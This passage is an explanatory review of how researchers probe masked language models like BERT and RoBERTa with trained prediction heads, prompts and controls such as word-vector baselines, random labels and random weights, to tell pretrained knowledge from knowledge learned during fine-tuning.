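BERT-large's vectors have 1,024 entries, so the head's hidden layer has 1,024 × 1,024 weights in W and 1,024 numbers in a. Layer normalization adds 1,024 scaling factors and the 1,024 numbers in β, for a total of 1,051,648. The output layer has a bias and a vector of 1,024 numbers for each of the 30,522 tokens in the vocabulary, or about 31.3 million numbers.

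With two candidates, all other words have a probability of zero and don't affect the loss, so nearly all of the output layer is left untrained. That leaves 1,053,698 parameters to train, including the two candidates' vectors and biases, or about 17,000 per example with 62 examples. BERT also uses the word vectors at the input, so a tester who trains them has to give the head its own copy to keep the encoder's input from changing.

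The head has so many parameters that it can fit its training examples without learning anything general. Even a single weighted sum of the 1,024 entries of h, plus a constant, can split up to 1,025 examples into any two groups, including random ones, unless the vectors are arranged in an unusual way. Perfect accuracy on 1,000 training examples is therefore no evidence that h holds the answer, and only accuracy on new items can provide it.

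The term "few-shot" applies only to the start of such a curve. He and colleagues use it for 10 or 20 examples, while a set of 4,000 is as large as some ordinary training sets. In *BitFit*, Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021) trained whole BERT models on tasks including two with only 2,500 and 3,700 training examples.

### Scores before and after training

The table shows Talmor and colleagues' results on three tasks. Each cell gives zero-shot accuracy, WS and MAX, in percent. Guessing would score 50% on Antonym Negation and Age Comparison, and 20% on Always-Never.

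| Model | Antonym Negation | Always-Never | Age Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 52 / 68 / 81 | 11 / 44 / 56 | 49 / 49 / 50 |
| BERT-large | 51 / 70 / 82 | 22 / 45 / 55 | 50 / 52 / 57 |
| BERT with whole-word masking | 57 / 70 / 81 | 10 / 46 / 57 | 70 / 82 / 100 |
| RoBERTa-base | 57 / 74 / 87 | 15 / 43 / 53 | 68 / 75 / 91 |
| RoBERTa-large | 75 / 85 / 91 | 14 / 44 / 55 | 98 / 98 / 100 |

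On Antonym Negation, BERT-large's score rises from chance to 82% with training. RoBERTa-base and BERT with whole-word masking both start at 57%, but RoBERTa-base ends six points higher, so a zero-shot score doesn't reliably predict the score after training. RoBERTa-large clearly leads. Its WS, which depends mostly on results from small training sets, is 85%, higher than the best score of any BERT model. But even a model without pretraining can learn much of this task from the same examples, so BERT-large's improvement doesn't prove that it could distinguish synonyms from antonyms before this training.

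On Always-Never, the models gain between 33 and 47 points, but always answering "sometimes" would score 35.5%. RoBERTa-large gains 41 points, and about half of that could come from learning which answer is most common. This task has only 1,000 training examples, so its curves are shorter and its WS isn't strictly comparable with those of the other tasks.

BERT-base and BERT-large probably gave the same zero-shot answer to every Age Comparison question. If a fixed preference for one word had been hiding usable knowledge about the ages, training should have removed that preference and raised accuracy. But after training, BERT-base stays at about 50% and BERT-large reaches only 57%. The models probably had little such knowledge, or at least none that carries over from the older training ages to the younger test ages.

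BERT with whole-word masking reaches 100% on the same task. It has the same size and architecture as BERT-large and trained on the same examples, so the difference must come from pretraining, where the two models differed in how the program chose the words to hide. Comparing two models this way is more informative than looking at how far one model's score rises.

### What training the head can change

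When there are two candidates, A and B, the model's answer depends on d, the score of A minus the score of B. The vector β and the word biases add the same amount to d in every sentence, so training them only moves the cut-off between A and B and doesn't change the AUC.

If training changes only the offset, the loss is lowest when A's average probability over the training examples equals the share of examples for which A is correct. In the earlier example with six age comparisons, the average probability of "older" was 86% for both models, but "older" was correct only half the time. Training would lower the offset by about 2.0, which corrects Model 1's answers but not Model 2's, just as subtracting the bias does.

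The same process teaches the head to favour more common answers. Similarly, when Kobayashi and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 on abstracts of machine learning papers, the correlation between the amount β adds to each word's score and the word's frequency in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62.

Training the rest of the head can help a model like Model 2, because it changes which features of h affect the answer. Suppose z has only two numbers, and is (3, 1) for a pair of antonyms and (3, −1) for a pair of synonyms. Suppose also that A is "not", B is "really", and the difference between their pretrained vectors, e(A) − e(B), is (0.5, 0). The pretrained head then gives no weight to the second number, which is the only one that differs between the pairs, so d is 1.5 for both and no cut-off can separate them. If training changes e(A) − e(B) to (0, 1), d becomes 1 for the antonyms and −1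 for the synonyms, and both answers are right.

Training W and a goes further, because it builds new features by combining the numbers in h. But no head can restore information that the encoder has lost, because the head produces the same output for any two sentences with the same h.

### Training only the final layer

Talmor and colleagues also froze the hidden layer and trained only the final layer to estimate how far h is from solving a task. On Antonym Negation, this lowered MAX by 7 to 9 points for every model, to 74% for BERT-large and 84% for RoBERTa-large. On Age Comparison, RoBERTa-large still reached 100%, while BERT with whole-word masking fell from 100% to 85%.

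They take success in this setup as a sign that the answer needs only a linear transformation of h, meaning weighted sums of its numbers. But the weighted sums are of the numbers in z, after h has gone through the fixed hidden layer and its GELU function. A model could therefore do badly here even if a weighted sum of h gave the right answer.

Poor training can also produce low scores. On Always-Never, RoBERTa-large has a WS of 26% when only the final layer is trained, which is below the 35.5% from always answering "sometimes". The final layer could easily learn to give that answer every time, so the low score is more likely due to training that was too short or changed the weights too slowly than to missing information in h.

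### Training other parts of the model

A tester can train far fewer parameters than the head contains, or far more. The table compares the options for a choice between two words and a model with vectors of 1,024 numbers, such as BERT-large or RoBERTa-large.

| What the tester trains | Numbers to train | Does h change? | What a high score on new items suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two word biases | 2 | no | the pretrained head separated the items but had the wrong cut-off |
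| Final layer | 2,050 | no | a weighted sum of the numbers in z gives the answer |
| Whole head | 1,053,698 | no | a small network can work out the answer from h |
| Five prompt vectors | 5,120 | yes | the fixed weights can produce the answer with a suitable input |
| About half of the encoder's bias terms | 122,880 | yes | a small change to the encoder is enough |
| Whole model | about 340 million or more | yes | a model of this design can learn the task |

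The results of He and colleagues show that the choice may matter little at first. With LAMA's handwritten templates and no training, RoBERTa-large correctly predicted 25.8% of the T-REx facts. The next table gives its accuracy with 10, 20 and 40 facts per relation. In the first row, the facts are part of the prompt. The prompt vectors in the second row start from the words of the handwritten template.

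| Method | 10 facts | 20 facts | 40 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in the prompt, no training | 49.0% | 50.3% | 50.0% |
| Training five prompt vectors | 49.4% | 49.7% | 52.5% |
| Training encoder bias terms | 49.2% | 52.4% | 54.5% |
| Training the whole model | 49.1% | 51.3% | 54.1% |

With ten facts, all four methods nearly double the score and end up within half a point of each other, although one changes no weights and another changes 355 million. From five or ten people's birthplaces, a model can learn that the answer should be a city and which cities are common answers, but not where hundreds of other people were born. Learning the type of answer can help because He and colleagues had noticed that many of the zero-shot errors were words of the wrong type. The gains level off at about 200 facts per relation, with an accuracy of 57.5%.

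He and colleagues tested whether a simple shift towards certain words could explain the gains. They trained only the word biases in one experiment and only the bias of the final hidden layer in another. Both approaches did far worse than training the encoder's bias terms or the prompt vectors. They conclude that the successful methods also change the model's inner vectors in a way that brings out stored knowledge.

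The experiment with the word biases is weak evidence that the gains involve more than a preference for cities. With five birthplaces to learn from, it can raise the scores of those five cities but not of any others. A bias in the hidden layer can raise the scores of other cities too, because cities have similar word vectors. It also did much worse, which is better evidence that the gains involve more than this preference.

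BitFit trains only the bias terms throughout the encoder, along with a new classifier. Ben-Zaken and colleagues tested it on eight standard language tasks. BERT-base averaged 82.4 with BitFit, 82.3 when they trained everything, and 62.1 when they trained only the classifier. They see this as support for the view that fine-tuning mainly exposes what a model learned in pretraining and teaches it little that is new.

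The small share of trained parameters, 0.09%, makes this argument look stronger than it is. In BERT-base, 0.09% is about 100,000 numbers, enough to learn a good deal from a few thousand examples. Training the same number of parameters picked at random from the whole model gave a score of 78.5, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the bias terms in particular. Changing the bias terms also changes the output of every later layer, and therefore h. The 20-point gap between the fixed encoder and the adjusted one could therefore come from knowledge that was hard to read from h, or from something the encoder learned from the examples.

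Learned prompts don't change any of the pretrained weights, so the model's factual knowledge seems more likely to come from pretraining. But they also change h, and the prompt vectors can store common answers, as OptiPrompt's high scores without a subject suggest.

Training the whole model gives the least evidence of what it knew beforehand. Lialin and colleagues report much higher scores for BERT-large after training than Talmor and colleagues do. Lialin and colleagues don't specify which weights they trained, but they probably trained the encoder as well as the prediction head.

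| Task | BERT-large, head only (MAX) | BERT-large, as trained by Lialin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym Negation | 82% | 94.8% |
| Age Comparison | 57% | 98.8% |
| Multi-hop Composition | 35% | 99.0% |
| Always-Never | 55% | 58.9% |

In Multi-hop Composition, where the model has to find the oldest of three people, BERT-large improves from chance to almost perfect accuracy. If the encoder did change, this improvement shows that BERT-large can learn to compare ages, and it fits the evidence that the model couldn't do so before. The gain on Always-Never is small, perhaps because the task depends on many separate facts about animals, food and objects, which 1,000 examples can't supply.

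### Training the head to follow instructions

The methods described so far train a model for one task or relation at a time. In *It's All in The [MASK]*, Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025) instead trained ModernBERT-large on many tasks at once so that it could do new ones without further examples. The resulting model, ModernBERT-Large-Instruct, has 395 million parameters and still produces answers with its original prediction head.

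They used FLAN, a collection of hundreds of datasets written as instructions and answers. From its 396 million examples, they kept those with a single-token answer, removed the tasks they wanted to test on, and limited the share of the largest datasets. This left 20 million examples. In most of these, the model is given an instruction and fills in one blank at the end. For multiple-choice questions, the answer is a letter such as "A" or "B", so the options can be any length.

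A programming error improved Clavié and colleagues' model. They had meant to mix in 20% ordinary pretraining examples, each with many hidden words, but mistakenly labelled the mask token as the correct answer for every blank. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, the model scored 37.1% without the extra examples, 41.8% with correctly labelled ones and 43.1% with the mislabelled ones. The advantage held across random seeds. They suspect that the mislabelled examples keep the model from fitting the training tasks too closely.

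ModernBERT-Large-Instruct did better on MMLU than two causal models of similar size, SmolLM2-360M (35.8%) and Qwen2-0.5B (33.7%), and came close to Llama-3.2-1B (45.8%). Clavié and colleagues call its score zero-shot because the training tasks didn't include MMLU. But the score doesn't measure the pretrained weights alone. After pretraining, the model was trained on about 16 million questions and instructions with known answers, and it may have learned facts from some of them.

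Comparing base models is more useful for judging what pretraining contributed. With the same instruction training, RoBERTa-large scored 33.1% on MMLU, ten points less than ModernBERT, which has a newer architecture, accepts longer inputs and was trained on more text from more varied sources. GTE-en-MLM-Large, which also has a modern architecture but was trained on less varied text, scored 36.7%. Clavié and colleagues therefore attribute most of ModernBERT's lead to its pretraining text, but the three models differ in several ways, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

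## Did the training reveal knowledge or create it?

After head fine-tuning, a correct answer can come from what the encoder learned in pretraining or from what the head learned from its examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) explains why accuracy alone can't distinguish the two. If the encoder's vectors preserve everything about the input, a flexible enough classifier with enough examples can learn any task from them, even one the encoder learned nothing about. Researchers therefore train the head again without, for example, the encoder, the sentence or the true labels, and compare the scores.

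### The same head on plain word vectors

Talmor and colleagues built a baseline without a pretrained encoder. It gives each of the first 20 tokens a GloVe vector, a list of 50 numbers that is the same wherever the word occurs. It joins these vectors into one list of 1,000 numbers, which it feeds to a head with the same design as BERT's and random starting weights. If this baseline does as well as BERT, the score doesn't depend on BERT's encoder.

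The baseline uses some pretraining, because GloVe vectors come from counts of which words occur together in a large body of text. It excludes only what the encoder adds to the individual words. For synonyms and antonyms, the vectors of the two words may already contain part of the answer.

On Antonym Negation, training raises the baseline, which has no encoder, from 47% to 80% and BERT-large from 51% to 82%. With 500 test questions, the final two-point gap could easily be chance. BERT-large's 31-point gain is weak evidence of pretrained knowledge, because the baseline gained 33 points. But the similar scores don't prove that BERT-large lacks the knowledge, since two models can reach the same score in different ways.

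RoBERTa-large reaches 91%, 11 points above the baseline. Its WS, the average that gives more weight to small training sets, is 85%, 18 points above the baseline. Its lead is larger when examples are scarce, as we would expect if pretraining supplied part of the ability.

### Removing the sentence

Talmor and colleagues also tested whether the models need the sentence. They kept only the blank and the words or numbers that determine the answer. An Age Comparison item became "24 ___ 55", and they trained the head to answer "blah" for "older" and "ya" for "younger". In a milder version, they replaced a few key words with nonsense, as in "A 21 year old person is ___ blah me in da".

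They measured how far accuracy fell at each training size and averaged the drops with the same weights as WS, counting any rise as zero. They call the result language sensitivity. Each cell in the table lists MAX in percent, then the average drop in points with nonsense words, then the average drop without the sentence.

| Model | Antonym Negation | Always-Never | Age Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
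| BERT-base | 81 / 2 / 9 | 56 / 3 / 8 | 50 / 0 / 0 |
| BERT-large | 82 / 5 / 9 | 55 / 3 / 8 | 57 / 1 / 0 |
| BERT with whole-word masking | 81 / 5 / 6 | 57 / 2 / 3 | 100 / 13 / 15 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87 / 10 / 16 | 53 / 2 / 6 | 91 / 24 / 25 |
| RoBERTa-large | 91 / 14 / 21 | 55 / 3 / 5 | 100 / 31 / 51 |
| Word-vector baseline | 80 / 0 / 0 | 56 / 1 / 2 | 79 / 0 / 0 |

On Antonym Negation, removing the sentence lowers RoBERTa-large's score more than twice as much as BERT-large's. Subtracting each model's drop from its WS gives a rough score without the sentence, about 64% for RoBERTa-large and 61% for BERT-large. Most of RoBERTa-large's 15-point lead disappears, and both models fall slightly below the baseline's 67%. RoBERTa-large's gain from pretraining therefore seems to lie in how it handles the two words within a sentence.

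This control has a weakness when the test is about word meaning. "Hot ___ cold" still contains both words, and an encoder that had learned that they are opposites could pass that information to the head without a sentence. A small drop therefore means the model makes little use of the sentence, but it may still have learned something about the words. A large drop is also slightly ambiguous, because an input of two words and a blank differs from the text the encoder was trained on.

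Age Comparison gives the clearest result. RoBERTa-large is almost perfect with the sentence and at chance without it, even after training. The word-vector baseline reaches 79%, so the numbers alone are enough to learn much of the task. RoBERTa-large's encoder passes a usable comparison to the blank only when the surrounding words indicate that one is needed. This fits its zero-shot errors, where changing the type of number reversed its answers. BERT with whole-word masking also reaches 100%, but it loses only 15 points without the sentence, and Talmor and colleagues infer that it learned part of the task from the examples.

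The zeros for BERT-base on Age Comparison mean nothing, since a model at chance has no accuracy to lose.

On Always-Never, the baseline scores 56%, and only BERT with whole-word masking does better, by one point. Removing the sentence lowers the models' scores by at most 8 points. Talmor and colleagues conclude that pretraining contributed little and that the models learned most of the task from the examples. The head may only have learned each template's most common answer. Yet in their closing summary, they list Always-Never among RoBERTa-large's successes. Their figures don't support this, and they may have meant Age Comparison.

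### Keeping test words out of the training set

A head can also do well on new pairs by memorizing single words. Suppose the training set pairs "cold" with "hot", "warm" and "mild", always with the answer "not". The head can learn to answer "not" whenever it sees "cold", and will then be right about "boiling" and "cold" without comparing them. *HyperLex* (2016), a dataset of word pairs, calls this lexical memorization. Its example is a model that sees "animal" paired with "dog", "cow" and "cat", and learns that "animal" is always the more general term.

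The remedy is to divide the words between training and test before dividing the pairs. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* does this with dictionary forms, so if "body" and "leg" are in the training set, "bodies" and "legs" can't appear in the test set either. Dividing the words first means discarding any pair with one word in each set.

Splitting the data by word can leave many pairs unused. If a tester randomly assigns 80% of the words to training and the rest to the test, about 64% of the pairs will have both words in training and 4% will have both in the test. The other 32% will have one word in each and be left out. Of the 4,500 pairs in Antonym Negation, only about 180 would remain for testing. Repeating the split with different words and combining the results allows more of the pairs to be used.

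The training and test sentences of Antonym Negation may share words, so the baseline's 80% and the higher scores of 82% and 91% may come partly from words memorized in training. RoBERTa-large's zero-shot score of 75% can't come from such memorization, because that test involved no training.

### Training on random labels

Hewitt and Liang measured how much a classifier can memorize. They worked with ELMo, a pretrained model older than BERT, and trained classifiers to label each word's part of speech with one of 45 tags. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one in every sentence, and trained the classifiers again. A classifier can only learn these tags by recognizing each word and remembering its tag. The difference between the two accuracies is its selectivity:

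selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

| Classifier | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the random one. Shrinking it to at most 45 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points. Dropout, a standard way to discourage memorization by switching off random parts of a network during training, didn't reliably help.

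BERT-large's prediction head has a hidden layer of 1,024 units, so it resembles the less selective classifier. This is a good reason to also report the score with only the final layer trained, which is 74% for BERT-large on Antonym Negation. But Talmor and colleagues give no such figure for the word-vector baseline, so it is unclear whether a model without an encoder would score as high.

A tester could use random labels on Antonym Negation by assigning "not" or "really" at random to each first word and using that answer for all of the word's pairs. If 80% of the test pairs start with a word from the training set, a head that has memorized every training answer would score 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90%. If no test word appears in training, the head can't do better than chance (50%), and the control is unnecessary.

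Two papers dispute what the random-label score measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random-label task is nothing like language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the random-label task, so the best model for that task only memorizes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the encoder's weights were also random. The score therefore depends on both the vectors and the classifier, and low selectivity may only mean that the vectors make words easy to recognize.

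*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) suggests replacing accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the vectors. This number is lower when a classifier learns the task quickly, so it measures much the same thing as WS.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still uses selectivity and treats a low value as leaving open whether the training revealed knowledge or created it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a more targeted control to test whether a model's vectors predict success on a question. A probe could do well by learning which positions in the text usually lead to success, so the control shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position. This preserves each position's success rate but removes the link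 between the labels and individual questions. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average AUC difference of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5.

The same idea would work for Antonym Negation. Shuffling the answers among pairs that share a word would preserve how often each word goes with "not" but remove the information about which pairs are opposites. If a head does no better with the real answers than with the shuffled ones, it has learned only about single words.

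### Models with random weights

The most drastic control keeps the model's architecture but replaces its pretrained weights with random numbers. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) did this in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* with OptiPrompt, which trains the prompt's vectors instead of the head. They used up to 1,000 training facts per relation and tested on different facts from LAMA. The last two columns of the table show the results of training the whole model.

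| Model | OptiPrompt, pretrained | OptiPrompt, random weights | Whole model, pretrained | Whole model, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 50.8% | 19.9% | 51.9% | 19.8% |
| BERT-large | 52.7% | 19.3% | 54.9% | 19.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 47.8% | 19.6% | 52.3% | 21.4% |
| Largest ALBERT | 44.6% | 16.9% | 52.8% | 21.1% |

A BERT-base model without pretraining gets a fifth of the facts right when given a trained prompt. It gets nearly all of these right by giving the most common answer for the relation.

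The words in a subject's name also help predict the answer. Zhong and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model that guesses from those words. It got 62.0% of the manufacturers right, compared with 8.9% for always giving the most common one, because it learned that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala. It scored 24.6% over all relations.

BERT-base may have learned some of the easily guessed facts in pretraining, so subtracting 19.9 from 50.8 doesn't give the share of facts it learned there. Zhong and colleagues instead divided LAMA into easy facts, which at least one model without pretrained knowledge could predict from the training data, and hard facts, which none could.

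| Prompt | Easy facts (10,546) | Hard facts (23,493) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt's advantage over the handwritten prompts comes almost entirely from the easy facts. OptiPrompt gains 34 points on the easy facts and nearly 9 on the hard ones. The gain on the hard facts is reasonable evidence that it brings out some knowledge the handwritten prompts miss.

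The control with a random model isn't conclusive, because a pretrained model may be better at exploiting the training data. AutoPrompt scored 0% on the random BERT-base, which alone would suggest that it learns nothing from the examples. But on the pretrained BERT-base, it found prompts for six relations that produce the most common answer more than 95% of the time. One of them gives "bishop" for every person in the relation about positions.

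A single random model can also be unusually good or bad by chance, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares the pretrained model with many random copies in a statistical test. A pretrained model that was no better than the random copies would beat all 100 of them only about 1% of the time. In one experiment, the random copies of a small causal model, Pythia-160M, kept the pretrained word vectors. A probe for geographical information still explained about 38% of the variation at the last layer, and the pretrained layers improved on the random ones only slightly. As with the GloVe baseline, much of the information was already in the word vectors.

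### A classifier that barely beats chance

Jang and colleagues tested the vectors for synonyms and antonyms more directly. They trained a classifier to tell synonyms from antonyms, using about 33,000 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs from ConceptNet, with roughly equal numbers of each relation. They trained it once with the encoder fixed and once with all the weights free to change. They also repeated the fixed-encoder test after training the encoders to match words with dictionary definitions. ELECTRA, in the last row, is pretrained to spot words that another model has replaced.

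| Model | Encoder fixed | All weights trained | Encoder fixed, after training on definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 55.0% | 85.6% | 60.1% |
| BERT-large | 53.5% | 92.5% | 59.8% |
| RoBERTa-base | 70.1% | 87.8% | 76.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 69.1% | 94.2% | 86.2% |
| ELECTRA-large | 72.7% | 95.4% | 82.9% |

Jang and colleagues conclude that the pretrained vectors contain little information about word meaning, and that the models do well after full training because they can change many weights to fit patterns in the examples. If so, BERT-base's rise from 55.0% to 85.6% is mostly new learning. Some of the rise may also come from memorized words, since Jang and colleagues don't describe keeping the test words out of the training set.

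Alternatively, BERT's vectors may contain the distinction but this classifier couldn't extract it. The classifier used only the last layer, whereas Diera and Scherp found most of the information about these relations in the middle layers of causal models. Jang and colleagues also report a single learning rate, five millionths, which is sensible for fine-tuning a pretrained encoder but may be too small for training a classifier from scratch.

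The score also looks suspiciously low. If words appear in both training and test, a classifier that can recognize words should do noticeably better than chance by remembering them. BERT-base's classifier barely did so with 33,000 examples. On Antonym Negation, a head trained on BERT-large's fixed vectors reached 82% with 4,000 examples, and plain word vectors were enough for 80%. Those pairs were more common and probably easier, but the contrast suggests that BERT-base's classifier made poor use of the vectors.

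The result for BERT is therefore poor evidence that the knowledge is absent. *Excess Separability* (2026) states the general rule that a failed probe shows only that it couldn't decode the property linearly at the chosen point. A simple next step would be to test every layer with a larger learning rate and run a word-vector baseline on the same pairs.

Training on definitions doesn't settle the question either. It raised RoBERTa-large's score by 17 points when the encoder was kept fixed, but by only 0.5 when all weights were trained. The encoder may have learned new word meanings from the definitions, or the training may have made knowledge it already had easier for the classifier to use.

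### An ability that came from training

The case for new learning is stronger in Multi-hop Composition, where the model has to find the oldest of three people. The five models that Talmor and colleagues tested scored between 29% and 33% zero-shot, no better than the 33% expected from guessing.

Training the head didn't help much. BERT-large reached 35% and RoBERTa-large 49%, compared with 48% for the word-vector baseline. Only BERT with whole-word masking clearly beat the baseline. It reached 65%, but needed close to 4,000 examples. Removing the sentence lowered the scores by 4 points at most, so the models used little of what they had learned about language.

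Lialin and colleagues, who probably trained the encoder too, got 99.0% from BERT-large and 100% from RoBERTa-large. BERT-base reached 86.0%, and DistilBERT, which has half as many layers, reached only 59.4%. Talmor and colleagues designed the task with different ages in the training and test sets, so a model can't get such scores by remembering particular ages. If Lialin and colleagues kept that split, BERT-large learned a general way of finding the oldest person.

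Pretraining may still have supplied some of the skills involved. RoBERTa-large could already compare two ages before any further training, although this didn't help it compare three. Training a BERT-large with random initial weights on the same examples would show how much of the 99.0% depends on pretraining.

Lialin and colleagues infer from the zero-shot scores that existing pretraining methods can't teach this skill, but zero-shot failure alone is too little evidence for that conclusion. The poor results with a trained head are better evidence that the models hadn't learned the skill.

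### Training without the right answers

All the trained tests so far give the model correct answers to learn from. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses random rewards to train causal models to solve arithmetic problems. The training method is reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat responses that earn a reward. Since random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, the model can't learn the answers from them.

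They compared two saved copies of the model OLMo-2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when it had begun training on more selective data. They trained both copies on the same responses with the same random rewards. When the earlier copy had written the responses, its own accuracy rose by an average of 0.6 points and the later copy's by 4.5. The later copy's best run went from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the earlier copy never got above 9.5%.

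Mao and colleagues conclude that the later copy had abilities it wasn't yet using. The average results are much less dramatic than those of the best run, though, and picking the best of 16 runs requires knowing the correct answers. The method also works only with models that write out responses, and the experiments include no masked models.

### Matching results to conclusions

For masked models, the tester still has to compare the trained score with the zero-shot score, the baseline and at least one control. The table shows this comparison for six of the results from Talmor and colleagues. The fifth column gives the average drop, in points, when only the blank and the two or three essential words or numbers remain.

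| Model and task | Zero-shot | Head trained (MAX) | Word-vector baseline (MAX) | Drop without the sentence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, Age Comparison | 98% | 100% | 79% | 51 | The model could do the task before training, but only with suitable wording and numbers |
| RoBERTa-large, Antonym Negation | 75% | 91% | 80% | 21 | Pretraining supplied part of the ability, and the examples may have supplied the rest |
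| BERT-large, Antonym Negation | 51% | 82% | 80% | 9 | The gain is weak evidence of pretrained knowledge, but the knowledge may still be there |
| RoBERTa-large, Always-Never | 14% | 55% | 56% | 5 | The examples can explain the whole gain |
| BERT-large, Age Comparison | 50% | 57% | 79% | 0 | The head found almost nothing useful in the vector at the blank |
| BERT-large, Multi-hop Composition | 33% | 35% | 48% | 3 | The head found nothing useful, so near-perfect accuracy after training the whole model is mostly new learning |
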